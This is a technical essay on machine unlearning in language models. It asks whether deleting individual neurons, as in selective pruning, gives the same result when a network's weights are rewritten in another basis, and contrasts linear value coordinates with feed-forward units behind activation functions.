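# Is neuron-targeted unlearning well defined when a neural network's basis can be changed?

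## Units, bases and the removal of knowledge from a language model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a trained model has learned, such as private data, a copyrighted text or the ability to write code, without retraining it from scratch. Most methods for large language models do this by further training, which changes many weights at once. A smaller group of methods looks for the individual internal values, usually called neurons, that matter most for the unwanted material and sets them to zero.

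Neuron-targeted unlearning relies on the assumption that a single neuron is a real part of the model. This assumption needs checking because an engineer can often change a network's weights so that every input still gives the same output but the internal activations differ. A neuron in the original network may then have no counterpart in the new one. How much the weights can be changed in this way depends on where the neuron is in the network.

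### One layer of a transformer

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) of a text. Today's large models are nearly all transformers, which are stacks of layers of the same design. For every token the model carries a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token alone, and each layer adds to it in two steps. If x is the vector on arrival at a layer, then

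x_mid = x + the summed outputs of the attention heads

x_next = x_mid + the output of the feed-forward block

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The formulas here leave out the normalisation that modern models apply to the vector before each of the two steps.

An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It has four matrices: query (W_Q), key (W_K), value (W_V) and output (W_O). For the token at position i, the head first computes how much weight to give each position j up to and including i:

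A_ij = softmax over j of (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

Here d is the number of coordinates inside the head, often 64 or 128, and softmax is a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights with a sum of one. The rest of the computation, in the order that Elhage and colleagues give, runs

v_j = W_V x_j

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

head output = W_O r_i

The softmax is the head's only nonlinear operation, and it acts on the weights between tokens, not on the coordinates of v or r. For a given set of weights A, the head computes its output from x using only multiplication and addition.

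The feed-forward block, also known as the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), treats each token separately:

FF(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

The matrix W_in maps the residual vector to a longer one, typically four times as long. Then σ, an elementwise activation function, acts on each coordinate by itself. ReLU, for instance, replaces every negative number with zero, and GELU is a smooth relative of it. W_out maps the result back to the length of the residual stream. Write a_u for the u-th coordinate after σ and w_u for the u-th column of W_out, and the block becomes a plain sum:

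FF(x) = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + a_3 w_3 + …

Each coordinate has its own vector, which the block adds to the stream in proportion to the coordinate's value. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of this sum as a memory, in which a coordinate's incoming weights detect a pattern and its outgoing vector holds what the model retrieves when the pattern occurs. Much of the hope of finding knowledge in single neurons depends on this interpretation.

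Many recent models use a gated version of the block. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, write it as W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and σ applies only to W_gate x. The output is still a sum over outgoing vectors, but coordinate u of the product replaces a_u.

### Where people speak of neurons

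Here, a unit is one coordinate of any activation vector inside the network. Papers define "neuron" less consistently. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that the word can mean a single dimension of any activation, but then uses it only for dimensions in the feed-forward block. Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for values that have passed through an elementwise nonlinearity.

Feed-forward units are the coordinates a_u between W_in and W_out. They are what most authors mean, and "MLP neuron" will always refer to them.

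Value coordinates are the units inside an attention head between W_V and W_O. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), whose method in *Dissecting Language Models* is the main example below, also remove these units. They distinguish "value" neurons (the coordinates of v, before the head mixes information across tokens) from "pre-out" neurons (the coordinates of r, after the mixing), and found almost no difference between removing the two kinds.

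Residual coordinates are the entries of the residual stream. Unlearning methods usually do not target them. Pochinkov and Schoots avoid them because they doubt that a task aligns with single dimensions of the stream. In *UnAct*, a method for image classifiers, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) do not count residual coordinates as units because every block writes to them. A residual coordinate has no incoming and outgoing weights of its own, unlike a feed-forward unit.

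### What a basis is

Suppose an arrow on a sheet of paper runs from a fixed point to a spot three centimetres to the right and four up. With the usual horizontal and vertical axes, its coordinates are (3, 4). If we rotate the axes, but not the arrow, until the first axis points along it, its coordinates become (5, 0). A basis is a choice of axes, and changing the basis changes a vector's coordinates without changing the vector.

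The result of setting a coordinate to zero depends on the axes. Erasing the first coordinate under the old axes leaves (0, 4), an arrow pointing straight up, while erasing it under the new axes leaves nothing. The instruction "set coordinate 1 to zero" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the axes. A direction, such as "along the original arrow", is itself a vector and need not lie along any axis.

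An activation vector is like a two-dimensional arrow, but with thousands of coordinates. A basis change replaces an activation vector z with Gz, where G is an invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix can undo), and adjusts the weights on both sides to compensate. When only linear maps surround z, multiplying the next weight matrix by the inverse of G keeps the output the same. An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately rules out most basis changes, because applying it in the new basis generally gives a different result.

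Researchers call a basis privileged when something singles it out from the others. The architecture can do this, as an elementwise activation function does for feed-forward units. Training can do it too, if it favours some axes over others that the architecture treats alike. For example, Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 that the architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that its coordinates are not arbitrary in trained models.

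### What unlearning is supposed to remove

Unlearning was originally defined in terms of training data. Let D be a model's training data, F the part to be removed (the forget set), and R the rest (the retain set). Under the strict definition that Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give in *Position*, unlearning is exact if the procedure yields the same distribution of models as training from scratch on R. The definition uses distributions because training is partly random. Exact unlearning is rarely feasible for a large model, so most work aims only for a model that is close to the retrained one by some measure.

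Yoon and colleagues allow that closeness to be measured on either the model's parameters or its behaviour. The choice matters here because a basis change moves the parameters, perhaps a long way, without changing the behaviour.

Removing a capability is a different aim. Someone who wants a model to stop writing code or helping with biological weapons usually cannot point to the training examples responsible. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that facts and capabilities may derive from records that nobody has identified. Success on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, therefore means lower accuracy on its questions, with no comparison to a retrained model.

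A method can achieve one aim and fail at the other. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that learned from mathematical solutions its developer had no right to use. If the model later fails on those particular problems but keeps the general skill it learned from them, the influence of the data persists. But if a model retrained without the data would have the skill anyway, deletion in the strict sense gives no reason to remove the skill. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for the strict sense. Much of the neuron-based work uses the word more broadly, and Pochinkov and Schoots explicitly mean the removal of an ability. In work of that kind, the forget set is a sample of text that shows the ability, whether or not the model trained on it, and the retain set is a sample of text on which the model's performance should not drop.

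### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots' selective pruning is a good running example because it is simple and they apply it to both feed-forward units and value coordinates. It needs no gradients or further training. In the main experiment, the forget set is computer code and the retain set is the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of its code filtered out.

The method starts from an observation about activations: most units sit near zero most of the time. Pochinkov and Schoots infer that zero is a unit's default, the value at which it conveys nothing in particular, and that a unit matters to a dataset to the extent that it departs from zero there. They propose four ways to measure the departure. With z for the unit's activation and N for the number of activations recorded on dataset D, the importance measures are:

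- frequency: the share of the N activations with z > 0
- mean absolute value: (1/N) Σ |z|
- root mean square: √((1/N) Σ z²)
- standard deviation: √((1/N) Σ (z − z̄)²), where z̄ is the unit's mean activation on D

Standard deviation fits the stated rationale a little differently from the other measures, because a unit stuck at a large constant value scores zero. The idea is that a unit that never varies cannot carry information. Frequency is not used for value coordinates, because no activation function there turns negative values into zeros. The default for feed-forward units is the mean absolute value.

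The selection score then compares the two datasets:

score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose one unit has a mean absolute activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text, and another has 2.0 on both. The first scores about 6 and the second about 1, so the method removes the first, although the second is far more active on code. A high score means that a unit is specialised for code, however large or small its activations are.

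To delete a feed-forward unit, the method sets the unit's row of W_in, its entry in the bias (a constant that many models add before σ) and its column of W_out to zero. This removes exactly one term from the sum a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + …. To delete a pre-out unit, it sets one row of W_V, the matching bias entry and one column of W_O to zero. The product W_O W_V, which determines what the head passes on from the tokens it attends to, is also a sum with one term for each value coordinate, and deletion removes one of those terms.

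Pochinkov and Schoots mostly repeat the cycle. They delete 2% of the feed-forward units, record activations again on the partly pruned model, compute new scores and delete another 2%. Repeating the cycle guards against backup, in which one part of a network sometimes takes over the function of a part that has been removed. For analysis, they continued for 50 steps, until no feed-forward units remained, whereas a practical user would stop once performance had fallen far enough on the forget set or too far on the retain set. Performance on code fell faster than performance on general text.

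Selecting units and deleting them are separate steps, and a change of basis can affect one without affecting the other. A score might rank units differently in a new basis even when deleting a given unit is the same operation in both bases. Or the deletion might have no equivalent in the new basis, and then improving the score would not help.

### Relatives of the method

In 2022, Dai and colleagues introduced a method for finding "knowledge neurons", the neurons that hold a particular piece of knowledge. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the method as scoring each feed-forward neuron by how much muting it lowers the log-probability of the right answer to a factual question. A year later, Wu and colleagues applied the approach to privacy with DEPN (Detect and Edit Privacy Neurons). According to *CLUE* (2025), DEPN uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes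 to leaking private information. Selective pruning uses activation statistics instead of gradients, and it targets a whole skill rather than a single fact.

Later methods change one of the two steps. For selection, *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) again combines four importance functions, but for models that take images as well as text. *U-CAN* (2026) contrasts activations on private and general data in recommendation systems, and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient on tokens the model made up.

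Several groups avoid deleting neurons outright. *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a mask that turns down about 1% of the feed-forward neurons by varying amounts, because neurons that help store the unwanted text often have other functions. Li and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and shift a neuron's input at inference time towards values typical of the retain set. *SIMU* (2025) uses an extension of DEPN's detector to find critical neurons, then trains only those. Muizz and colleagues weaken selected units of an image classifier over up to 20 rounds without removing them.

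Each of these methods assigns a number to every coordinate it considers and acts on the coordinates whose numbers stand out. The coordinates come from the file in which the developer happened to store the weights. A second file with different weights can give the same output for every input. A method is equivariant if it turns both files into models that still agree on every input. Is selective pruning equivariant, or does what it removes depend on the basis in which the function is written?

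## What "well defined" requires, and why a purely linear layer fails

Selective pruning is not equivariant where a unit has only linear maps on both sides, as a value coordinate does. Deleting such a unit can affect two models quite differently, even if they gave identical outputs beforehand. Whether this makes the method ill defined depends on what "well defined" means, which for an unlearning method could be at least three things.

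### Three meanings

The least demanding requirement is that a procedure be *repeatable*, meaning that it produces the same edited model each time it is run on the same weight file with the same forget and retain sets. Selective pruning is repeatable once its user has fixed the text samples, the constant ε and a rule for choosing between units with equal scores.

A procedure is *function-level* if its result depends only on the function that the original model computes.

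A procedure is *knowledge-level* if what it removes corresponds to a piece of knowledge or a skill, such as one fact or the ability to write code, with no unrelated material mixed in.

A function-level procedure is not necessarily knowledge-level. Deleting an entire layer has the same effect however the layer's weights are written, but it removes everything the layer does, including grammar. A unit may also carry exactly one fact in one weight file, so deleting it there removes only that fact, but the same instruction does something else in an equivalent file.

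When mathematicians ask whether an operation is well defined, they usually mean it in the function-level sense. For example, one half can be written as 1/2 or 2/4. Tripling the numerator gives 3/2 or 6/4, which are equal, so it is an operation on numbers. Adding one to the numerator gives 2/2 or 3/4, which are not equal, so it is only an operation on ways of writing numbers.

### A test based on the model's function

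Let θ stand for a complete setting of a model's weights and f_θ for the function that the model computes with them. Let E be an editing procedure, with its forget and retain sets held fixed, that takes in weights and returns new weights. Then E is function-level if, for every pair of weight settings θ and θ′,

f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x) for every input x

implies

f_E(θ)(x) = f_E(θ′)(x) for every input x.

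If the procedure has random steps, the condition applies to the distribution of edited functions. Retraining from scratch on the retain set meets the condition because it never uses the old weights. A filter that blocks certain outputs also meets it, since the filter acts only on outputs.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of function-preserving changes, uses the term "fibre" for the set of all weight settings that give the same function. Basis changes move a model within its fibre, but they do not always reach every point in it. A method must therefore be equivariant under basis changes to be function-level, but this may not be enough.

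The test has a precedent in work on explaining a model's outputs. Attribution methods give each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a share of the credit for the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed as an axiom that two networks should receive identical attributions if their outputs are equal for all inputs. They reasoned that if an architecture has more degrees of freedom than a function needs, several parameter settings can produce that function, and the attributions should not depend on which one is used. DeepLIFT and LRP, two popular methods at the time, violate this axiom.

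Attributions are easy to compare across equivalent networks because the networks have the same inputs. Hidden units have no such shared labels, so unit 17 in one network need not match unit 17, or any other unit, in the other. The test for unlearning therefore has to compare the functions the networks compute after the edit rather than the lists of deleted units.

Comparing the weights directly would not work either, since equivalent files can have very different weights. Also, according to *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), an arbitrarily small shift in the weights can change the function by an arbitrarily large amount. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) compares an unlearned model with a retrained one by their outputs, using the divergence between their predicted distributions, the mean squared difference between their raw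 scores and the gap in test accuracy. The same measures allow a more lenient function-level test, in which the two edited models only have to agree closely.

### Choosing a unit and removing it

Suppose θ′ is θ rewritten in another basis. Removal passes the test if, for every unit i in θ, there is a unit j in θ′ such that deleting i from θ and deleting j from θ′ give the same function. Selection passes if the method chooses j in θ′ whenever it chooses i in θ.

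Reordering the units affects neither scoring nor removal, provided that each unit's score depends on its own activations and not on its position in the file. Rescaling can change the ranking without changing what removal does. If we multiply a value coordinate by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the output stays the same, and deleting the coordinate still removes the same contribution. But a method that ranks units by their raw activation on the forget set might now put this one first. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that rescaling alone can produce any ranking under one common gradient-based score.

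### What deletion does between two matrices

Take a layer that applies two matrices in turn with nothing between them, so that y = W_2 W_1 x, and let z = W_1 x be the r activations in the middle. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

W_2 W_1 = (W_2 G⁻¹)(G W_1)

The right-hand side describes a second weight file, with activations Gz, that computes exactly the same function. This also works for layers with biases. Zhao and colleagues show that a bias added to z is multiplied by G, while one added to y stays the same. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) concludes more generally that the coordinates of z are defined only up to an invertible linear map.

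To delete unit i in the original file, set row i of W_1 and column i of W_2 to zero. Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and let I be the identity matrix. The product becomes

W_2 (I − e_i e_iᵀ) W_1 = W_2 W_1 − W_2 e_i e_iᵀ W_1

The subtracted matrix is column i of W_2 times row i of W_1, which is one of the r terms that add up to the product. Following the same instruction in the second file gives

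W_2 G⁻¹ (I − e_i e_iᵀ) G W_1 = W_2 W_1 − W_2 u vᵀ W_1

where u is column i of G⁻¹ and vᵀ is row i of G. Since G G⁻¹ = I, row i of G times column i of G⁻¹ equals 1, and so vᵀu = 1.

For an input with activations z (in the original coordinates), the deletion subtracts (vᵀz)W_2 u, so it has no effect when vᵀz = 0. The vector v therefore determines which inputs the deletion affects and by how much, while u determines what it subtracts from them.

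The equation vᵀu = 1 is also the only restriction on the pair. For any u and v that satisfy it, the vectors w with vᵀw = 0 form a space of dimension r − 1 that does not contain u. Adding u to a basis for this space therefore gives r linearly independent vectors. The matrix with u as column i and the basis vectors as the other columns is invertible, so it can serve as G⁻¹. Multiplying vᵀ by this matrix gives 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, so vᵀ is row i of G. Kim proves the same fact as a lemma.

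"Delete unit i" can therefore mean subtracting W_2 u vᵀ W_1 for any u and v with vᵀu = 1, depending on the basis used to write the weights. An attention head with 128 value coordinates has 128 possible single-unit deletions in its stored basis, but across all bases the possible deletions form a continuous family with 254 free parameters.

Kim also identifies the basis changes under which every deletion still has a counterpart. If the product has rank r ≥ 2, the r terms stay the same apart from their order only if G has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and each column. Such a G only reorders and rescales the coordinates. Any other G mixes them, so at least one deletion has no counterpart.

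Deletion also differs from erasing a direction from the output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) treats the case in which u and v are the same unit vector, and shows that the edit removes one term and leaves the rest unchanged. The remaining terms may have components along W_2 u, which stay in the output. Projecting the output away from W_2 u would remove them too. The two operations agree in general only if the surviving output directions are orthogonal to the deleted one.

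### Two facts and one rotation

A layer with two units shows what this means for unlearning. Suppose an input that calls for fact A produces the activations (1, 1), and an input that calls for fact B produces (1, −1). If p and q are the two columns of W_2, the layer's output is p + q for fact A and p − q for fact B.

Deleting a unit cannot remove A while keeping B. Deleting unit 1 removes p from both outputs, leaving q for A and −q for B. Deleting unit 2 leaves p for both, so later layers can no longer distinguish the two facts.

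Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

G = (1/√2) × [1 1; −1 1]

(A semicolon separates the rows.) Fact A now has activations (√2, 0) and fact B has (0, −√2). The columns of W_2 G⁻¹ are (p + q)/√2 and (q − p)/√2, so the outputs are still p + q and p − q. The function is the same, but deleting unit 1 now reduces the output for A to zero and leaves the output for B unchanged.

Like the rotation, the shear G = [1 1; 0 1] protects B. It tilts one axis and leaves the other in place. Deleting unit 1 now has u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1). Since vᵀz = 0 for fact B, its output is unchanged. For A, vᵀz = 2, so A loses 2p and its output becomes q − p, the negative of the output for B.

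| Weights | Deletion | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| any of the three | none | p + q | p − q |
| original | unit 1 | q | −q |
| rotated | unit 1 | 0 | p − q |
| sheared | unit 1 | q − p | p − q |

The rotation also changes selection. With A as the forget set and B as the retain set, both original units have a mean absolute activation of 1 on each set, so selective pruning gives them equal scores of about 1. After the rotation, unit 1 averages √2 on A and 0 on B, so its score is very large, while unit 2 scores zero. Selective pruning would therefore find the right unit in the rotated file, but no score could do so in the original, where neither unit responds only to A.

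The example depends little on the specific numbers. If r facts have linearly independent activation vectors, a basis aligned with those vectors gives each fact its own unit, while other bases spread each fact over all the units. Finding that one unit of a linear layer carries one fact therefore partly reflects the choice of basis. When there are more facts than units, as is surely normal in a large language model, no basis can give every fact its own unit.

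### How much the deletions can differ

Kim has measured the disagreement between bases in the worst case. The measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The theorem has three conditions: r is at least 2, the r columns of W_2 are linearly independent, and so are the r rows of W_1. Write M for the product W_2 W_1, and let σ_r be its smallest nonzero singular value (the singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its principal input directions). Fix a label, say unit 1, and let G range over all invertible matrices. The change in M from deleting that unit can then have any Frobenius norm from σ_r upwards:

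{ ‖W_2 u vᵀ W_1‖ : vᵀu = 1 } = [σ_r, ∞)

Deleting a unit reduces the rank of M from r to r − 1, and by the Eckart–Young theorem every matrix of lower rank is at least σ_r away from M. This gives the lower limit, which some basis attains. There is no upper limit because we can keep u fixed and add to v any multiple of a vector perpendicular to u. The product vᵀu is still 1, but the subtracted matrix grows continuously and without bound as the multiple increases.

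The two-fact layer illustrates the range when W_1 and W_2 are both the identity matrix. Both singular values of M are 1, and deleting unit 1 changes M by exactly 1 in both the original file and the rotated one. After a shear with t in place of the upper-right 1, the change is √(1 + t²). With t = 100, deleting one of the two units changes M by about 100, although M's own norm is only √2, so the edited layer no longer resembles the original with something removed.

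The rank conditions mean that no coordinate is redundant. Without them, W_2 could send some u to zero, so a deletion might change nothing. With r = 1, the single unit has no other unit to mix with, and deleting it removes the whole product in every basis.

The change can grow without bound only in a severely skewed basis, with very large entries in G, and nobody is likely to store a model that way. Under rotations alone, u and v are the same vector of length one, and the change cannot exceed the largest singular value of W_2 times that of W_1. But an ordinary rotation was enough to change whether fact B survived. Kim's norm also measures a change in a matrix, not in the model's answers. Real inputs may seldom activate the affected part, or the difference may not affect the output of later layers. Two edited models could then behave alike although their products differ, but the algebra does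 not guarantee this.

### What a change of basis leaves alone

The product W_2 W_1 is the same in every basis because G cancels. So is anything calculated from the product, including its rank, its singular values, the inputs it maps to zero and the outputs it can reach. Kim shows that if two pairs of matrices meet the theorem's rank conditions and have the same product, exactly one G turns one pair into the other. Under these conditions, any quantity that is the same in every basis therefore depends only on the product.

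Deleting all r units sets the product to zero in any basis, so removing the whole linear block passes the function-level test. Deleting k units always lowers the rank by k, but which part of the layer's function is lost depends on the basis.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* points out that cosine similarity, a common measure of how far two vectors point the same way, can change with the basis. In the original two-fact layer, the activations for A and B are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. After the shear, they are (2, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of about −0.45. However, whether two activation vectors are linearly independent does not depend on the basis.

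Some procedures respect these limits. Kim constructs a gradient-based score that no basis change can alter, but it rates the product as a whole, not individual coordinates. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) designs neural networks that take low-rank adapters as input. Each adapter is a product of two matrices that developers train and add to a large model's weight matrix, and the networks handle equivalent pairs of factors consistently. Procedures on a linear layer can therefore pass the function-level test, although deleting single units fails it.

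### The user with one checkpoint

An engineer may object that this doesn't matter in practice. The company has one checkpoint (a saved file of weights) and wants a version that cannot write code. The engineer runs selective pruning on that file and measures the result. If performance on code has collapsed and performance on general text has held up, the method has worked, even if it would have done worse on a rotated file that nobody uses. For this purpose, the method only has to be repeatable on the file the company has.

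The reply successfully defends the edited model, because the algebra casts no doubt on measurements that the engineer makes after the edit. But anyone who relies on it can no longer say "this unit held the skill", only "zeroing this coordinate of this file reduced the skill". A published list of units to delete then means nothing without the exact file, and an auditor who wants to know whether the knowledge is gone has to test the model's behaviour, since a row of zeros proves little. The stored basis also has no special status if only the measured result counts. Another basis might give a better result, as it did for the two facts, so the choice of basis becomes one more setting to tune.

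There may also be more than one checkpoint. Kim lists routine deployment steps that rewrite a model's weights without changing its function. Some quantisation methods, which store weights with fewer bits, first shift scale from one matrix to the next, and one compression method rotates the internal representation before deleting rows and columns. Shifting scale can affect which units a method selects. Rotation also changes the effect of deleting a coordinate of the rotated representation. Pruning before such a step may therefore produce a different model from pruning after it.

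Defenders of neuron deletion can fairly add that further training, the usual way of unlearning, fails the function-level test as well. Multiply W_2 by a positive number c and divide W_1 by c, and the function stays the same. Kim calculates how one gradient step on a loss L, with learning rate η, then changes the product. Leaving out a term in η², the change is

−η (c² W_2 ∇_{W_1}L + c⁻² ∇_{W_2}L W_1)

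with both gradients taken at the original weights. The size of the step depends on c, and its direction generally does too, so fine-tuning two equivalent files with the same settings can produce two different functions.

Failing the test is thus no reason on its own to prefer fine-tuning to pruning. However, neuron-targeted methods appeal largely because people hope they can find where a fact is stored, and nobody supposes that a gradient step does this. The function computed by a purely linear layer doesn't support that hope. Support would have to come from something that singles out the stored basis, such as an activation function applied to each unit.

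## The case that an activation function makes a neuron a real target

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues divided a transformer's vectors into those with a privileged basis and those without one. They call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture, such as ReLU, encourages features (the properties of the input that a network represents) to line up with single coordinates. The vectors with a privileged basis are the tokens, the attention weights between tokens, the output scores and the activations in the feed-forward block. A coordinate of a token vector or of the output scores is an entry in the vocabulary, and a coordinate of the attention weights is a position in the text. Of these vectors, only the feed-forward activations have coordinates that are internal units a developer might delete. Elhage and colleagues write that it doesn't really make sense to look at the "neurons" of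 the residual stream or of a value vector, which have no privileged basis.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model, to explain why an activation function matters. The basis of these embeddings can be changed without changing the model, so there is no reason to expect one coordinate to differ from any other direction. An activation function "breaks the symmetry" and creates a privileged basis. The paper usually reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates of a privileged basis, and it treats such a basis as the minimum needed to ask what a neuron means. A privileged basis does not guarantee that features line up with neurons.

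The position combines a mathematical claim, that an activation function limits how the weights can be rewritten, with an empirical one, that features tend to line up with units as a result. Elhage and colleagues already had mixed evidence for the empirical claim in 2021. Feed-forward neurons were harder to understand than they had expected, except for some about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Whether deletion is function-level depends only on the mathematical claim. Neither paper is about unlearning, but if that claim holds, a feed-forward unit is part of the function itself, while a value coordinate is only part of one way of storing it.

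### Which basis changes pass through an activation function

Let z = W_in x + b be the pre-activations of a feed-forward block, the values just before the activation function σ. Suppose an engineer replaces z with Az, where A is an invertible matrix, by multiplying W_in and b by A. The next matrix can undo the change if A has the same effect before σ as some invertible matrix B has after it:

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z

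Replacing W_out with W_out B⁻¹ then restores the original output. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) calls the matrices A that meet this condition the intertwiner group of σ.

Without an activation function, σ(z) = z and every invertible A qualifies. For ReLU, checking three choices of z rules out almost all of these matrices. As before, e_j is the vector with a 1 in position j and 0s elsewhere, and a_ij is the entry of A in row i and column j.

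1. Let z = −e_j. ReLU turns z into zero, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is ReLU applied to minus column j of A, which is zero only if the column has no negative entries. So A has no negative entries at all.
2. Let z = e_j. The left-hand side is now column j of A and the right-hand side is column j of B, so B = A.
3. Let z = e_j − e_k, with k different from j. ReLU turns z into e_j, and row i of the condition becomes max(0, a_ij − a_ik) = a_ij. If a_ij is positive, a_ik must be zero.

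Each row of A therefore has at most one nonzero entry. Since A is invertible, it has exactly one in each row and each column, and that entry is positive. Such a matrix reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number. Every such matrix qualifies, because ReLU(ct) = c ReLU(t) whenever c > 0.

Godfrey and colleagues prove a similar result for any elementwise activation function that is not a straight line and is differentiable except at finitely many points. Differentiating the condition with respect to z_j gives

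σ′((Az)_i) a_ij = b_ij σ′(z_j)

Suppose row i had two nonzero entries, a_ij and a_ik. Changing z_k alone would then change the left-hand side for some values of z, but never the right-hand side. So each row again has only one nonzero entry, and the remaining task is to find the factors c for which σ(ct) is a constant multiple of σ(t).

Suppose scaling an activation function's input by c multiplies its output by a constant. For tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, that constant must be 1 or −1. Comparing slopes at zero shows that c equals the constant, so c is also 1 or −1. GELU is t times Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, so Φ(ct)/Φ(t) would have to be constant. If c is positive, the ratio tends to 1 as t grows, so Φ(ct) = Φ(t) and c = 1. If c is negative, the ratio can't be constant because its numerator falls as t grows while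 its denominator rises.

Gated blocks need a separate argument. SwiGLU, the version in Llama-style models, computes W_down(σ(g) ⊙ u), where g = W_gate x, u = W_up x and σ is SiLU, a smooth function much like GELU. No activation function acts on u, so one might expect u to have the freedom of a linear layer. But the coordinate-by-coordinate product ties each entry of u to one gate. Suppose A acts on g, C acts on u and B undoes both afterwards. With u = e_j, the condition becomes

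c_ij σ((Ag)_i) = b_ij σ(g_j) for every g

If c_ij is nonzero, (Ag)_i can depend only on g_j, so each row of C can have only one nonzero entry. C can therefore only reorder and rescale coordinates, and the gates must be reordered in the same way. SiLU allows no rescaling of the gates, for the same reason as GELU, but each coordinate of u can be multiplied by any nonzero factor. Kim lists this rescaling of W_up and W_down, with the gate fixed, among the exact symmetries of Llama-style blocks.

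| Activation function | Allowed changes besides reordering | Source |
|---|---|---|
| none (identity) | any invertible matrix | Godfrey and colleagues |
| ReLU | a positive factor for each unit | Godfrey and colleagues |
| tanh | a change of sign for each unit | Zhao and colleagues |
| GELU | none | Godfrey and colleagues |
| SwiGLU | a nonzero factor for each coordinate of u, none for the gates | Kim for the factor; the argument above for the limit |

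The entry for SwiGLU covers changes that treat g and u separately.

Although GELU looks much like ReLU, rescaling its units can introduce a substantial error. Godfrey and colleagues measured this error by comparing GELU(ct) with c GELU(t) for t drawn from a standard normal distribution. For large c, the root-mean-square difference grows as about 0.127c. The root mean square of c GELU(t) is about 0.65c, so the error approaches a fifth of the unit's output.

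ReLU singles out the units in the sense that their axes can be worked out from the allowed changes of basis alone. These changes are exactly the matrices that map the set of positive half-axes to itself. Any other finite set of directions that all these matrices map to itself must also lie along the axes, because stretching one coordinate of a vector with at least two nonzero coordinates changes its direction, and different stretches give infinitely many directions. The axes of a linear layer can't be worked out this way, because its allowed changes treat all directions alike.

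### Deletion under the allowed changes

Let r_u be row u of W_in, b_u its bias and w_u its outgoing vector. Unit u then adds w_u σ(r_u · x + b_u) to the output. Reordering moves this term to another place in the sum. Rescaling a ReLU unit by c gives

(w_u / c) ReLU(c r_u · x + c b_u) = w_u ReLU(r_u · x + b_u)

The allowed changes leave a unit's contribution to the block's output the same, because the two sign changes cancel for tanh and the factors on W_up and W_down cancel for SwiGLU. Deleting the unit therefore removes the same function of x in every file that the allowed changes can produce. A block with 4,096 feed-forward units has the same 4,096 possible single-unit deletions in all of these files, whereas an attention head's value coordinates have a continuous family of possible deletions. The removal step passes the function-level test for these changes, although rescaling can still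 affect the scores used to choose which unit to remove.

The earlier layer with two facts shows why a rotation no longer works. Put ReLU between its two matrices. Fact A has pre-activations (1, 1), which ReLU leaves alone, so the output is p + q. Fact B has (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0), so the output is p. Now rewrite the layer with

R = (1/√2) × [1 1; 1 −1]

This matrix combines a rotation with a reflection and is its own inverse. It sends fact B to (0, √2). ReLU leaves that vector unchanged, and applying R again gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The output for B changes from p to p − q, so the new file computes a different function. The plain 45-degree rotation used earlier is worse because it sends B to (0, −√2), which ReLU sets to zero.

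Different outgoing weights cannot repair this. Consider a third input with pre-activations (0, −1). In the original file, both units are off and the output is zero. After R, the pre-activations are (−1/√2, 1/√2), and ReLU leaves (0, 1/√2). Fact B gives (0, √2), so both inputs activate only the second unit, and B activates it twice as strongly. B's output is therefore twice the third input's for any outgoing weights. In the original file, B's output is p and the third input's is zero, so no outgoing weights can reproduce both outputs unless p is zero.

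Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a trained five-layer image classifier with about 87% accuracy. They transformed one layer's weights with a random matrix, froze the network up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy fell significantly less after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. This result agrees with the algebra but supports it only modestly, because the extra training let the later layers adapt to either change and the network is much smaller than a language model.

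### Reading a unit off the function

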